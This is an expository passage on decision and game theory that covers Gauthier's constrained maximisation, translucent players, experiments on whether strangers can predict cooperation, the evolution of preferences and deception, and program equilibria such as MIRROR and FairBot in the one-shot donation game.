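In an evenly mixed population, the accuracy needed is 2/3, the same as for an unconditional giver facing a predictor who gives only to givers. A constrained maximiser among mostly straightforward maximisers needs much higher accuracy, because nearly every mistake loses her 1 and she seldom meets anyone who might give in return.

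### Waiting for each other

Constrained maximisers may fail to cooperate even when their dispositions are perfectly visible. On Gauthier's definition, a constrained maximiser such as Ruth gives if she thinks it likely enough that Carl will give. If Carl has the same disposition and both know it, each knows only that the other will give if he or she expects a gift. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, points out that nothing follows about what either will do, so both may keep while waiting for the other to give.

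Defining a constrained maximiser instead as someone who gives to other constrained maximisers is circular, because nobody can tell who counts as one without already knowing who counts as one. Richmond Campbell suggested tying the definition to something people can check independently, such as a readiness to return a gift when moving second. Ruth then gives when she sees this readiness in Carl, whatever he may be thinking about her. The suggestion also fits the hitchhiker case, where the driver wants to know whether the hitchhiker has this readiness.

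Conditional plans can also clash. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one player plans to do the same as the other, who plans to do the opposite. No pair of moves satisfies both plans. If each plans to imitate the other, they satisfy their plans whether both give or both keep, and the plans don't determine which they do.

Nigel Howard avoided this problem by arranging conditional plans in levels. Carl might choose a rule for responding to Ruth's move, and Ruth a rule for responding to Carl's rule. If Carl's rule is to imitate her move, and Ruth gives only when that is his rule, they both give, and neither gains by changing their own rule alone. As the encyclopedia notes, Howard's scheme doesn't explain how players decide who chooses which rule. It also doesn't explain why Carl should expect Ruth to follow her rule when she would gain by ignoring it.

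Another difficulty is how people come to have their dispositions. Gauthier's inequality takes r as given, as though only Ruth were choosing a disposition. Sobel, in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, asks what happens if she thinks other people's dispositions are not fixed independently of hers. Mintoff finds it inconsistent to treat others as strategists when Ruth chooses an act but as fixed when she chooses a disposition. Franssen concludes that the argument applies only to a single actor who joins a population of rule-followers, not to a group of people who are all choosing rationally.

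In the donation game, with p at 0.8 and q at 0.3, Ruth should become constrained if she expects more than 30% of the others to be constrained and should stay straightforward if she expects fewer. If everyone chooses at once, each person has to guess how many others will become constrained. An expectation that few will change is self-fulfilling if everyone shares it, and so is an expectation that most will. Ruth can use Gauthier's inequality to decide what to do once she has an expectation, but the group can't use it to settle which expectation to have.

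Sobel also disputes Gauthier's claim that cooperation collapses unless constrained maximisers shut out everyone else. In Sobel's three-player example, two constrained maximisers cooperate and get 3 each, while the third player, a straightforward maximiser, shares in the proceeds without contributing. If either of the two stopped cooperating, the other would stop too and each would get only 2, so both keep cooperating.

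### From a good disposition to a rational act

Suppose Ruth does best by being constrained. Gauthier held that it is then also rational for her to give, because an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that was best to have. Parfit's story of the coconut already gave a reason to doubt that inference. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh tried to show that it fails even by Gauthier's own standard.

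In *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1991), MacIntosh divides the dilemma into stages. The players first show each other their dispositions, then Carl acts, then Ruth does. Before Carl acts, a conditionally cooperative disposition is best for Ruth because it gets him to give. Once he has given, she has nothing more to gain from it, and a defector's disposition is best. If Ruth should act on whichever disposition is best, she should switch and keep. Carl can foresee this, so they both keep, as in the original dilemma.

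Gauthier could answer that Ruth cannot change her disposition once she has it. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) replies that being unable to escape a disposition doesn't make it rational to act on. He finds two accounts of constrained maximisation in Gauthier's writing. On the first, it is a mechanism, like a strong habit or a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that makes Ruth give regardless of what she wants at the time. She has then arranged to behave irrationally later, though making that arrangement may have been sensible. On the second, she has acquired a new preference for cooperating with people like herself, strong enough to outweigh the gain from keeping. Giving is then rational and voluntary, but nothing constrains her, since she is doing what she most wants.

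A causal theorist can accept either account. A mechanism is a form of precommitment, and a new preference changes the payoffs. If Ruth values giving to a fellow cooperator in itself at more than 1, keeping no longer dominates when she meets one, and giving ranks higher by the causal formula. By her original payoffs, she was right to acquire the preference if Carl could detect it before he moved.

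The preference has to be specified carefully. Amartya Sen had proposed that people act as if they most wanted both sides to cooperate. MacIntosh objects that someone with this preference still wants to defect if the other person defects. Each person's choice therefore depends on what the other will do, and when neither can see the other's move, two such people may fail to settle on cooperation even if they know each other's preferences. MacIntosh instead proposes a preference for cooperating with people who have the same kind of preference and defecting against everyone else, including people who cooperate unconditionally.

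Sobel resists the idea that a preference can be rational because having it is advantageous. Someone who is sure that only people who don't want wealth get it has good reason to rid herself of the desire if she can. But Sobel thinks her desire could still be perfectly rational, because she might go on wanting wealth for what it is and what it makes possible, however long she thought about it.

### Passing for a cooperator

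If constrained maximisers prosper because of how they appear, a player who only appears constrained should do even better. Suppose that half the population are constrained and recognise one another 80% of the time. An impostor whom they accept just as often averages 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.2 in the donation game, compared with 0.65 for the constrained maximiser in the earlier example.

Gauthier's inequality already accounts for impostors, since q is how often a pretence succeeds. Its right-hand side always exceeds 1, because exploiting a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating with her. So if impostors pass as cooperators as often as real cooperators do, p/q is only 1 and constrained maximisation loses. Gauthier therefore needs it to be harder to fake a cooperative disposition than to show a real one, and no argument about rationality could establish that, because it depends on how much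 people's faces reveal.

Gauthier thought that people have some control over how well they detect sincerity. Esmaeili quotes his remark that people who fail to develop this ability will find that constraint doesn't pay, and may then wrongly conclude that constraint is irrational. For Gauthier, their mistake was neglecting the ability. That seems fair to someone who can learn to read people better, but it helps her little if the people she meets learn to deceive at the same rate. Over many generations, the outcome depends on which dispositions spread.

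Being easy to read can also harm a cooperator who accepts poor terms. Gauthier distinguished people who cooperate only on nearly fair terms from people who accept any arrangement that leaves them even slightly better off than no cooperation. When others recognise that someone is of the second kind, they will offer her as little as they can, much as Carl offered a cent in the ultimatum game. Gauthier therefore counted only people who insist on nearly fair terms as constrained maximisers.

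### When a change of plan may leak

Gauthier's agents benefit because others can see their dispositions before anyone moves. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass studied players who think others may notice when they change their minds. Ordinary game theory assumes *opaque* players, so if Ruth switches from giving to keeping, Carl still does what he was going to do. Halpern and Pass call Ruth *translucent* if she believes that Carl might notice the switch, perhaps from a guilty look, and respond to it.

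Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, apply this idea to the donation game. Ruth intends to give, and she thinks that Carl will give with probability β. If she decided to keep instead, she thinks he would notice with probability α and keep too. Then

U(give) = βb − c

U(keep) = (1 − α)βb,

so she does at least as well by giving when

αβb ≥ c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, αβ must be at least 1/3. If Ruth is certain that Carl means to give, a 1/3 chance of detection is enough. If she thinks he is as likely to keep as to give, the chance must be at least 2/3. If β is below 1/3, even certain detection wouldn't make giving worthwhile, because Carl is too unlikely to give in the first place.

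A causal reasoner can use this calculation without changing her theory. In the ordinary donation game, Carl's move was part of the fixed background, K. Now Ruth's choice affects his move, so K instead contains facts such as "Carl will give unless he sees Ruth change her mind". Given such a fact, deciding not to give saves Ruth 1 but can lose her the 3 she would have received from Carl.

Carl may also wrongly detect a change of plan when Ruth sticks to her intention. If he does so with probability f, her expected payoff from giving falls to (1 − f)βb − c, and the condition becomes (α − f)βb ≥ c. It therefore depends on how much more likely Carl is to withhold his gift if she changes her mind. If he would otherwise certainly give, and he reads her correctly with probability s whether or not she changes her plan, then α is s, f is 1 − s, and the condition is (2s − 1)b ≥ c. In the running example,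 s must again be at least 2/3, but this threshold now determines whether giving is causally the best act, whereas with a predictor it only determined which of two dispositions was better.

This works only if Ruth's change of mind causes the sign and Carl sees it before he moves. Ruth gets no reason to give from a blush he sees too late or from an opinion he formed of her yesterday. She may be quite readable in both cases, but nothing she decides now affects what he does.

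Capraro and Halpern want to explain why people cooperate in laboratory games, where the players are usually anonymous and connected only by computer, so they can't see a guilty look on each other's faces. They suggest that people apply beliefs from daily life, where others often do notice such signs, to settings where those beliefs are "arguably inappropriate". They cite findings by Thomas Gilovich and colleagues that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, and that people think their disgust shows more than it does. Pictures of watching eyes also make people give more, possibly by making them feel observed.

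Translucency fits some experimental results. Cooperation in one-shot dilemmas rises with the ratio of benefit to cost. It reached almost 80% in one experiment where the ratio was 10, and at that ratio αβ need only be 0.1. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found that about 90% of players defected when they knew the other's choice, but only 63% did when they didn't. Translucency predicts such a difference because a player who has already chosen can't respond to a leak. An evidential reasoner could show the same pattern, though, since her choice is no evidence about a move she has already seen.

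Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that a model in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off also accounts for the effects of changing the payoffs. They call for experiments to find out whether people believe they are translucent and how large α is. Their condition applies only to someone who starts out intending to give. They defend this starting point with evidence that people who must decide quickly cooperate more than people who must wait.

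A mistaken belief that plans leak could last a long time. If everyone believes that α is high and expects others to give, everyone gives, so their expectations about one another are correct. Nobody changes plan, so nobody finds out whether others would have noticed a change. A causal reasoner with these beliefs cooperates because she overestimates how much her face reveals, and she will stop if she discovers her mistake.

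### How well strangers predict one another

*The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, reports an experiment on whether strangers can tell who will cooperate. Participants talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that a game would follow. Each then privately chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two and predicted what those two would do. About 74% of the choices were cooperative, so random predictions of cooperation would have been right about 74% of the time and random predictions of defection about 26%. The participants' predictions of cooperation were right 81% of the time, and their predictions of defection 57%.

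About 76% of the predictions were right. This is above the 2/3 threshold, but that threshold assumes that Carl reads givers and keepers equally well. The figures imply that participants expected cooperation from about 89% of the people who cooperated and about 60% of those who defected. If Carl gave to everyone he expected to give, a giver would average 3 × 0.89 − 1, or 1.67, and a keeper would average slightly more, 3 × 0.60, or 1.80. In the running example, giving comes out ahead only if the gap between the two rates is more than 33 percentage points, and here it is 29. At 29 points, the benefit would have to be more than about 3.4 times the cost.

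Later results vary with the information observers had. In the study by Manson and colleagues, students talked without knowing that a game would follow, and they guessed their partners' choices no better than chance. In *We Can See Inside* (2016), Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay again used games announced in advance. They ran three new experiments, combined the results with data from two earlier ones, and found that people predict partners' choices better than chance after meeting face to face. One possible reason for the difference is that people who know about the game can discuss it and make commitments, which gives their partners relevant information to judge.

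For *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012), Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven used a television show in which contestants played a Prisoner's Dilemma for money. They asked viewers how likely each contestant was to cooperate, before and after the contestants spoke to each other. The viewers correctly expected more cooperation from women and from contestants who volunteered a promise. But on average, they rated contestants who cooperated only 7 percentage points more likely to do so than those who defected. If Carl's probability of giving equaled such an estimate, a giver would do better than a keeper only if the benefit were more than 14 times the cost.

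Faces alone seem even less useful. Bastian Jaeger and colleagues (2022), in *Can People Detect the Trustworthiness of Strangers Based on Their Facial Appearance?*, paid students for accurate judgments of people in photographs. The judgments were unrelated to how trustworthy those people had actually been.

On this evidence, a stranger who has watched or talked to Ruth usually can't predict her choice well enough to make a disposition to give worthwhile for her at a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, though a stranger comes close after a long conversation about an announced game. When the benefit is a thousand times the cost, as in the desert ride, even the television viewers' small advantage over guessing would be enough.

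The experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan also separates having a readable disposition from leaking a change of plan, because participants chose in private after the conversation had ended. Ruth's partners had already formed their impressions of her by then, and changing her mind could not affect those impressions. A causal reasoner in her place would keep, even if she had spent the half hour wishing she were visibly the kind of person who gives.

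## Which dispositions spread when preferences are visible or hidden

A population can become more cooperative without anyone deciding that it should, even though no individual can become visibly cooperative just by wishing to. If cooperative people do better than others, they may raise more children, or other people may imitate them. The share of cooperators is an input to Gauthier's inequality, whereas evolutionary models describe how that share changes.

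### Preferences, play and fitness

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the *indirect evolutionary approach* in 1992. In such a model, people have preferences over a game's outcomes that need not match its material payoffs. They meet in random pairs, and each does what she most prefers given what she expects the other to do. The material payoffs they collect count as their *fitness*, and preferences whose holders collect more become more common. In the older, direct approach, acts themselves spread or die out.

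Güth (1995) used the method in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* to explain why people retaliate when it is too late to prevent the damage. In the earlier deterrence case, Ruth's taste for revenge protects her property if Carl can see that she is vengeful. If he can't, he attacks whenever he thinks fewer than half of the people he might meet are vengeful. A vengeful victim then gets a payoff 1 lower than a selfish one, so hidden vengefulness never does better than selfishness.

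People in these models do not choose their preferences. Ruth retaliates because she wants to, and the causal formula recommends retaliating given what she wants. The models test whether people with such preferences end up with more than people without them. Gauthier instead asked which disposition a rational person would choose to have.

### How much a partner can see

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya varied how visible preferences are. In their model, each player sees the partner's preferences with probability p and otherwise learns nothing about them. Players can have any preferences over the outcomes, including indifference between all of them. Roughly, an outcome is stable if no small group of newcomers, whatever their preferences, can do better than the existing population.

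When p is 1, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that the players could not both get more by both acting in some other way. When p is 0, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with its material payoffs. If neither player randomises, the same requirements hold for p close enough to 1 or to 0. But an outcome can meet the requirement and still be unstable. In the donation game, mutual giving is the efficient outcome and mutual keeping is the only Nash equilibrium.

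### The secret handshake

Suppose that preferences are visible and everyone keeps. A few newcomers arrive who are indifferent between all outcomes, so any act is a best reply for them. They can keep when they meet residents and give when they meet each other. If they make up a share ε of the population, their average payoff is 2ε and the residents get 0. At 1% of the population their advantage is only 0.02, but that is enough for them to spread, and the advantage grows as they do.

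Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, gave the name "secret handshake" to a signal that lets newcomers to a population recognise each other without seeing each other's preferences. Sending it doesn't lower their payoffs. The signal can move a population from a worse equilibrium to a better one, where nobody gains by changing course. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the improvement is temporary. Once most people give to anyone who signals, an impostor who signals and then keeps gets 3 from each of them, while they get 2 from each other. If preferences were fully visible, the others would recognise the impostor.

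Even then, cooperators have to be extremely strict. Suppose residents still give to someone who keeps 10% of the time. A newcomer who keeps that often averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1, more than the 2 that residents get with each other. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) constructs preferences that prevent this. Residents with these preferences are willing to give if the partner is certain to give, but prefer to keep if there is any chance that the partner will keep. They give to each other, and someone who keeps even occasionally gets nothing from them.

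Such strictness is self-defeating if p is even slightly below 1. When a resident can't see whom she has met, a few keepers in the population are enough to make her keep. Even when she recognises another resident, she has to consider that he may not have recognised her, in which case he will keep. Heller and Mohlin find that in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is unstable whenever p is less than 1.

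Mutual keeping is unstable whenever p is above 0, because newcomers who give when they recognise each other average a payoff of 2pε. So the donation game has no stable outcome when p is between 0 and 1.

When p is 0, newcomers cannot recognise each other. Keepers are then always 1 ahead of givers, as in Gauthier's model when nobody can tell the two kinds apart, so keepers spread until nobody gives.

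| Chance of seeing the partner's preferences | If everyone keeps | If everyone gives |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | Stable | Keepers invade |
| p between 0 and 1 | Newcomers who recognise each other invade | Unstable |
| p = 1 | Newcomers who recognise each other invade | Stable if residents are strict enough |

The middle row suggests that even a tiny chance of recognition undermines mutual keeping. This depends on the recognition being certain when it happens. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, considers signals that can mislead. If they are almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, however often players receive them. (An equilibrium is strict if each player would do worse by changing, as in mutual keeping.)

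In the donation game, even a low rate of false recognition can put a small group of cooperative newcomers at a disadvantage. Suppose they are 1% of the population and recognise each other 90% of the time. If they also mistake more than about 1.8% of the residents for their own kind, they give away too much and do worse than the residents. If they were 10% of the population, they could mistake up to 15% without falling behind. Strangers' impressions of each other are usually vague, and in the experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, participants expected cooperation from about 60% of the people who defected. With errors on that scale, a few cooperative newcomers would not spread.

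In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton defend the assumption that preferences are fully visible by arguing that people who deal with each other repeatedly can learn each other's preferences. This is reasonable for neighbours or business partners, but it doesn't cover strangers who meet once.

### When deception can evolve too

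Facial expressions may reveal what someone wants, but people's ability to control their expressions also evolved. Heller and Mohlin therefore let preferences and the ability to deceive evolve together. Each person has a level of cognitive skill, and higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. When two people of different levels meet, the more skilled one has some chance of deceiving the other. If she succeeds, she sees the other's preferences and can make him believe anything about what she will do. Otherwise, both see each other's preferences and play accordingly.

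The *effective cost of deception* is the smallest value obtained by dividing each higher level's cost by its chance of deceiving someone of the lowest level. Mutual cooperation is stable only if this value is at least as large as the gain from defecting against a cooperator, which is 1 in the donation game.

Suppose skill at deception costs 0.3 and fools a resident half the time. The effective cost is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and a deceiver among cooperators averages 2 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 = 2.2, so she does better than the residents. If the skill worked only a quarter of the time, the effective cost would be 1.2 and she would average 1.95. When cooperation is stable, nobody acquires the skill, because it wouldn't raise their payoff.

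The benefit b makes no difference here, whereas in the earlier calculations about predictors, a larger benefit made a cooperative disposition worthwhile at lower accuracy. This is because Heller and Mohlin's deceiver knows whether she has succeeded before she acts. If she has failed, she gives and still gets 2. If she had to keep without knowing, she would get 3 or nothing, and a skill that reduced her payoff by 0.3 would have to work about 77% of the time to be worth having. With a benefit of 1,000, it would have to work more than 99.9% of the time. Heller and Mohlin deliberately made deception very powerful, and they expect cooperation to remain stable if deception is weaker.

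When deception takes so few resources that cooperation can't last, mutual keeping isn't stable either, because equally skilled people still see each other's preferences and can use the secret handshake. The model then has no stable state. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such a population would cycle endlessly from trusting cooperators to a mixture of deceivers and deceived, and back.

### The cost of a complicated strategy

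Newcomers who use the secret handshake have to identify each partner and respond accordingly, while a resident who always keeps needs no such ability. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this extra complexity lowers the newcomers' fitness and so blocks the invasion. If it reduces their payoff in the donation game by 0.01, newcomers who make up a share ε of the population average 2ε − 0.01, so they do worse than residents when ε is below 0.5%. A penalty this small stops a few scattered newcomers, which is all that formal stability requires, but it would not stop a larger group that arrived together.

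In a simpler kind of altruism, a person adds some fraction of her partner's payoff to her own. In the donation game, any fraction above 1/3 makes Ruth give to everyone. Keepers take her gifts and give nothing back, however visible her altruism is, because keeping is better for them whatever she does.

Such altruism can be profitable where the partner responds to it. In the game that DiGiovanni and colleagues use, each player chooses a number, which we can think of as effort. A player who chooses *a* while the other chooses *a'* earns

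a(κa' + 1 − a),

where κ measures how much the other's effort helps. With κ at 0.5, two selfish players earn 0.444 each. A visible altruist who counts her partner's payoff at 1/3 works harder. This makes it worthwhile for a selfish partner to work harder too, and she ends up with 0.446. Two such altruists earn 0.469 each. Earlier models found that the only stable weight on the partner's payoff is κ/(2 − κ), which is 1/3 here. When κ is negative, so that effort harms the partner, the weight is negative too. Spiteful people then take over, and everyone earns less than in a selfish population.

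Those models assume that people always best-respond to their own preferences and to what they expect of the partner, so anyone with suitably visible preferences can change what they do. DiGiovanni and colleagues add people who play a fixed act regardless of their partner, and altruism and spite are then no longer uniquely stable. If working out a best response lowers a player's payoff by any amount, the only stable strategy in a single game is to play the act that selfish players would choose in equilibrium.

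Altruism and spite returned in simulations where agents played two different games and received a penalty for each rule they used. A single weight on the partner's payoff can guide behaviour in both games, whereas using a different fixed act in each game requires two rules. In most of these simulations, the penalty per rule was 100 or 200 times the penalty for calculating a best response. DiGiovanni and colleagues admit that this ratio might look unrealistic, but argue that learning a new habit for every situation could well take more effort than developing a general ability to calculate.

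### Choosing one's partners

In the models so far, players meet at random. Suppose instead that a giver's chance of meeting a giver is higher than a keeper's by a margin σ. Givers then do better than keepers if 3σ > 1, even when nobody can see anyone's preferences. This threshold, about 33 percentage points, is the same as the one in the previous section for the gap between a partner's readings of givers and keepers.

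Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull studied such sorting in 2013. Wang and Wu (2026) recount in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* that the successful type puts weight σ on what would happen if both players acted as she does, and the remaining weight on her own payoff. In the donation game, giving is worth 2σ − (1 − σ), or 3σ − 1, more to her than keeping, so she gives when σ is above 1/3.

In Wang and Wu's model, people choose their partners, and any two people who would both prefer to be together can leave their current partners. People who care only about the joint payoff can do badly because they may accept a partner who takes nearly all of it. Two other types do well when preferences are visible. One puts the joint payoff first and her own share second, and leaves a partner who takes too much. The other, called *parochial efficient*, values only dealings with her own kind and tries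 to maximize the joint payoff in them.

When preferences are hidden, only the parochial type is sure to persist. A person of the first type may hesitate to leave a bad partner for someone who could be worse. A parochial person does not value dealings with outsiders, so she loses nothing by her own standards if the new partner is another outsider.

For this to work in the donation game, selfish people must end up in groups that others can tell apart from the parochial ones, since a selfish person in a group of givers would not give. Wang and Wu analyse the final arrangement, not the steps that lead to it. They suggest informally that people could learn who is who by watching others change partners and how they then behave. Strangers who meet once and leave no record cannot learn this way, so the result gives them little reason to expect cooperation.

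### Fitness and rational choice

Some authors treat competitive success as a test of decision theories. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates competition between followers of different theories and argues for adopting whichever theory is most effective at maximising utility.

The models of preference evolution can't be used against causal decision theory in this way, because they compare preferences, not decision theories. Except for those who play fixed acts, everyone in these models takes the partner's strategy as given and does what she likes best, much as a causal reasoner would. A causal reasoner with the newcomers' preferences could use the secret handshake as well as anyone. When preferences are visible, people who care only about their own material payoff lose out, whatever decision theory they follow.

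The spread of a disposition does not show that the acts it produces are rational. Spite can spread because it changes how other people behave, even though a population of spiteful people is poorer than a selfish one. Once her partner's choice was fixed, someone who cared only about her own payoff would have no reason to act spitefully. She would also have no reason to give, even if people who keep were dying out.

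## Players who can read each other's programs

People's preferences are hard to see, but anyone with a copy of a program can read its exact decision rule. In a *program game*, Ruth and Carl each submit a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's text as input, and the two programs then play the donation game once for their owners. Neither program has to identify the other's owner, so the game can be anonymous as well as one-shot.

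The economist R. Preston McAfee, in an unpublished 1984 paper, and J. V. Howard, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), independently showed that programs can cooperate in such a game by recognising copies of themselves. The economist Ariel Rubinstein discussed the idea in a 1998 book. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

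### A program that recognises its own text

Howard's program, MIRROR, gives if the other program's text is identical to its own and keeps otherwise. If Ruth and Carl both submit it, both programs give and each player gets 2. If Ruth submits anything else, Carl's program keeps, so she gets 0 if hers keeps and −1 if hers gives. The same holds for Carl, so two copies of MIRROR are a program equilibrium. Keeping is still the dominant move, but "always keep" is not a dominant program, because Carl's program responds to Ruth's text.

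Howard's program can recognize an exact copy of itself without containing its full text, which would require an endless series of copies. It consists of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the other program consists of the quoted passage followed by that passage in quotation marks, which is true only of an identical program. Ruth's program could instead run Carl's to see what it does, but if his runs hers in turn, neither ever finishes.

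Suppose five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always keep enter a donation-game tournament in which each program plays every other once. Each copy of MIRROR scores a total of 8, and each keeper scores 0. Impostors can't exploit MIRROR as they exploit the secret handshake, because the signal is the program itself, and any program that passes as a copy is a copy and therefore gives.

MIRROR's weakness is that it depends on the exact text. Howard notes that adding a few spaces to one line would produce a new program that recognises itself just as well, but the old and new versions would keep against each other. Players therefore have to agree on the same text beforehand. He suggests comparing only the part of each program that plays the dilemma, so that programs with other differences could still cooperate. But if two people wrote that part differently, their programs would still fail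 to match, even if both versions did the same thing.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A program could instead check what the other program will do, regardless of how that program is written. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies *FairBot*, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will give to it. FairBot gives if it finds a proof and keeps otherwise. It gives to a program that always gives, because the proof is easy, and keeps against one that always keeps. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never gives to a program that keeps, so its owner never ends up with −1.

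Two copies of FairBot give to each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other, like constrained maximisers who give only if they expect a gift. Critch put the case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first. Let G be the statement that both copies give. The following argument for G assumes that there is no limit on the length of proofs.

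1. Each copy gives if there is a proof that the other gives. Anyone who reads the code can therefore prove that *if G has a proof, then G is true*.
2. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that if a proof system can prove "if G has a proof, then G is true", it can also prove G.
3. So G has a proof. Each copy finds it and gives.

Löb's theorem is surprising because one would expect to be able to prove "if this has a proof, then it is true" about any statement. To see why the theorem holds, let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then G is true". (Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves.) Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Combining this with L, it can prove G, and by step 1, G is then true. So if L has a proof, G is true. This is L itself, so the reasoning so far is a proof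 of L, and G follows.

A real program cannot search forever, so Critch limits FairBot to proofs of at most k characters. The code now guarantees only that G is true if it has a proof *within the limit*, and the proof from the argument might be too long. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which shows that two copies of FairBot give whenever k is large enough. Roughly, the proof has to include k, but writing a number takes few characters (a million takes seven digits), so as k increases, the limit grows faster than the proof.

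The result also covers programs that are not copies, including ones written by different people in different programming languages. Two programs cooperate if each gives whenever it finds a proof that the other will give, and each searches proofs up to a sufficient length, with a higher limit for longer opponents. If Carl submits such a program, Ruth can get his gift only by submitting a program that provably gives, so her payoff can't exceed 2. The same holds for Carl if Ruth submits one, so two such programs form a program equilibrium.

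FairBot is still far from practical. Even with a two-symbol alphabet, there are more than 10³⁰ texts of 100 characters, so a program that tried them all would never reach a proof of useful length. FairBot also fails to cooperate with MIRROR, which gives only to copies of itself.

### Choosing a program and choosing a move

When Ruth submits a program, she can cause Carl's program to give. If she is a causal reasoner, the fixed background K therefore includes which program Carl submits, but not the move it makes. Let r be her probability that he submits FairBot and g her probability that he submits a program that always gives. Otherwise he submits one that always keeps. Then

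U(FairBot) = 2r + 2g

U(always keep) = 3g.

FairBot is better if 2r > g, so she submits it unless she thinks Carl is at least twice as likely to submit an unconditional giver as a FairBot. Her program is a precommitment that his program can check before it moves. Unlike a constrained maximiser among people who misread each other, she does not risk a payoff of −1. If she is sure that Carl's program always keeps, both of her options are worth 0. Two programs that always keep are also a program equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible for causal reasoners but does not guarantee it.

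Suppose Ruth submits a program that applies the causal formula when it has to move. Carl's program already has the text of hers, and her program's move cannot change that text. Keeping is therefore worth 1 more than giving, so her program keeps. FairBot finds no proof that Ruth's program will give, so it keeps too, and both players get 0. A causal reasoner who foresees this will not submit a program that reasons causally.

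Critch concludes that classical game theory and causal decision theory are inadequate for describing programs that reason about each other's code. He points out that a program benefits from giving through the other program's examination of its code, which happens before it gives. This describes a program at the moment of play, but the conclusion seems too strong for the person who submits the program, because a program equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, and a causal reasoner can work it out.

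Howard describes a case in which a slow program faces Newcomb's problem. Its opponent runs on a fast computer and has time to run the slow program, see what it will do, and make the same move. The slow program gets 2 from the fast one if it gives and 0 if it keeps. If it follows causal decision theory when it moves, it will keep, although a causal reasoner writing a program for this opponent would make it give. Howard adds that for every program there could be another with enough time to forecast it, so no program could forecast all the others.

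### Why nobody can observe every strategy

MIRROR and FairBot read the text of the other player's program, which is different from observing the other player's strategy. Wärneryd (2009) proves in *Observable Strategies* that no game can let players fully observe each other's strategies and respond in any way they like. A strategy in such a game would have to specify a response to every strategy the other player might have. Given any supposedly complete list of strategies, we can define a new one that responds to each strategy on the list by doing the opposite of what that strategy does against itself. The new strategy differs from each strategy on the list in how it responds to that strategy, so the list was not complete.

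Gauthier's constrained and straightforward maximisers illustrate the problem. A player can respond to these two dispositions in four ways, including the perverse one of giving only to straightforward maximisers. These four responses are themselves dispositions, so each must specify how to treat all four. That can be done in sixteen ways, and so on without end.

The proof doesn't apply to program games because they allow only strategies that can be written as programs that finish. Ruth could write a program that runs the other player's program against a copy of her own and then does the opposite of what that program did. But if it met its own copy, it would have to run itself, which would have to run itself again, and it would never reach an answer. The proof therefore doesn't rule out MIRROR or FairBot, but it does count against speaking of a disposition that "defects against everyone else"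 without defining the set of alternatives.

Wärneryd fixes this by letting players see only which class the other's strategy belongs to. With two classes, A and B, there are four strategies, since a player can give or keep against each class. The table shows what Ruth gets in the donation game under two of Wärneryd's ways of sorting these strategies into classes, if Carl gives to A and keeps against B.

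| Ruth's strategy | If A contains only Carl's strategy | If A contains all strategies that give to A |
|---|---|---|
| Give to A, keep against B | 2 | 2 |
| Give to both | −1 | 2 |
| Keep against A, give to B | 0 | 0 |
| Keep against both | 0 | 0 |

Ruth can't get more than 2 in either column, so it is an equilibrium for both players to use Carl's strategy. In the right-hand column, Carl can't distinguish a copy of his strategy from one that gives to everybody, but he only needs to know whether Ruth would give to a cooperator. Wärneryd shows that with enough classes, two players can come as close as they like to any possible pair of payoffs in which each gets more than the other could limit them to.

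He doubts that people have traits that reliably reveal their class, because impostors would acquire those traits too. Players who reported their own class would have a reason to lie.

### Seeing only how alike two players are

A player may know very little about another's program except that it resembles their own, for example because both come from the same developer. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which each program receives a single number measuring how different the two programs are. One such game is this report's running example, the donation game, with 1 added to every payoff.

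In that example, Ruth and Carl each submit a threshold, and a player's program gives if the difference it sees is no greater than the threshold. The difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both submit a threshold of 1, both always give and each gets 2. If Ruth lowers hers to 0.9, the gap is 0.1. Carl's program then gives 90% of the time and hers 80%, so she averages

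0.9 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.9.

If she lowers her threshold by a small amount d, she saves 2d by giving less often but loses 3d because Carl's program also gives less often. If she raises it by d, she loses 3d and saves nothing. Mutual giving is therefore an equilibrium, and it would remain one as long as the benefit were at least twice the cost. Thresholds of 0 or less, at which both programs always keep, are also an equilibrium.

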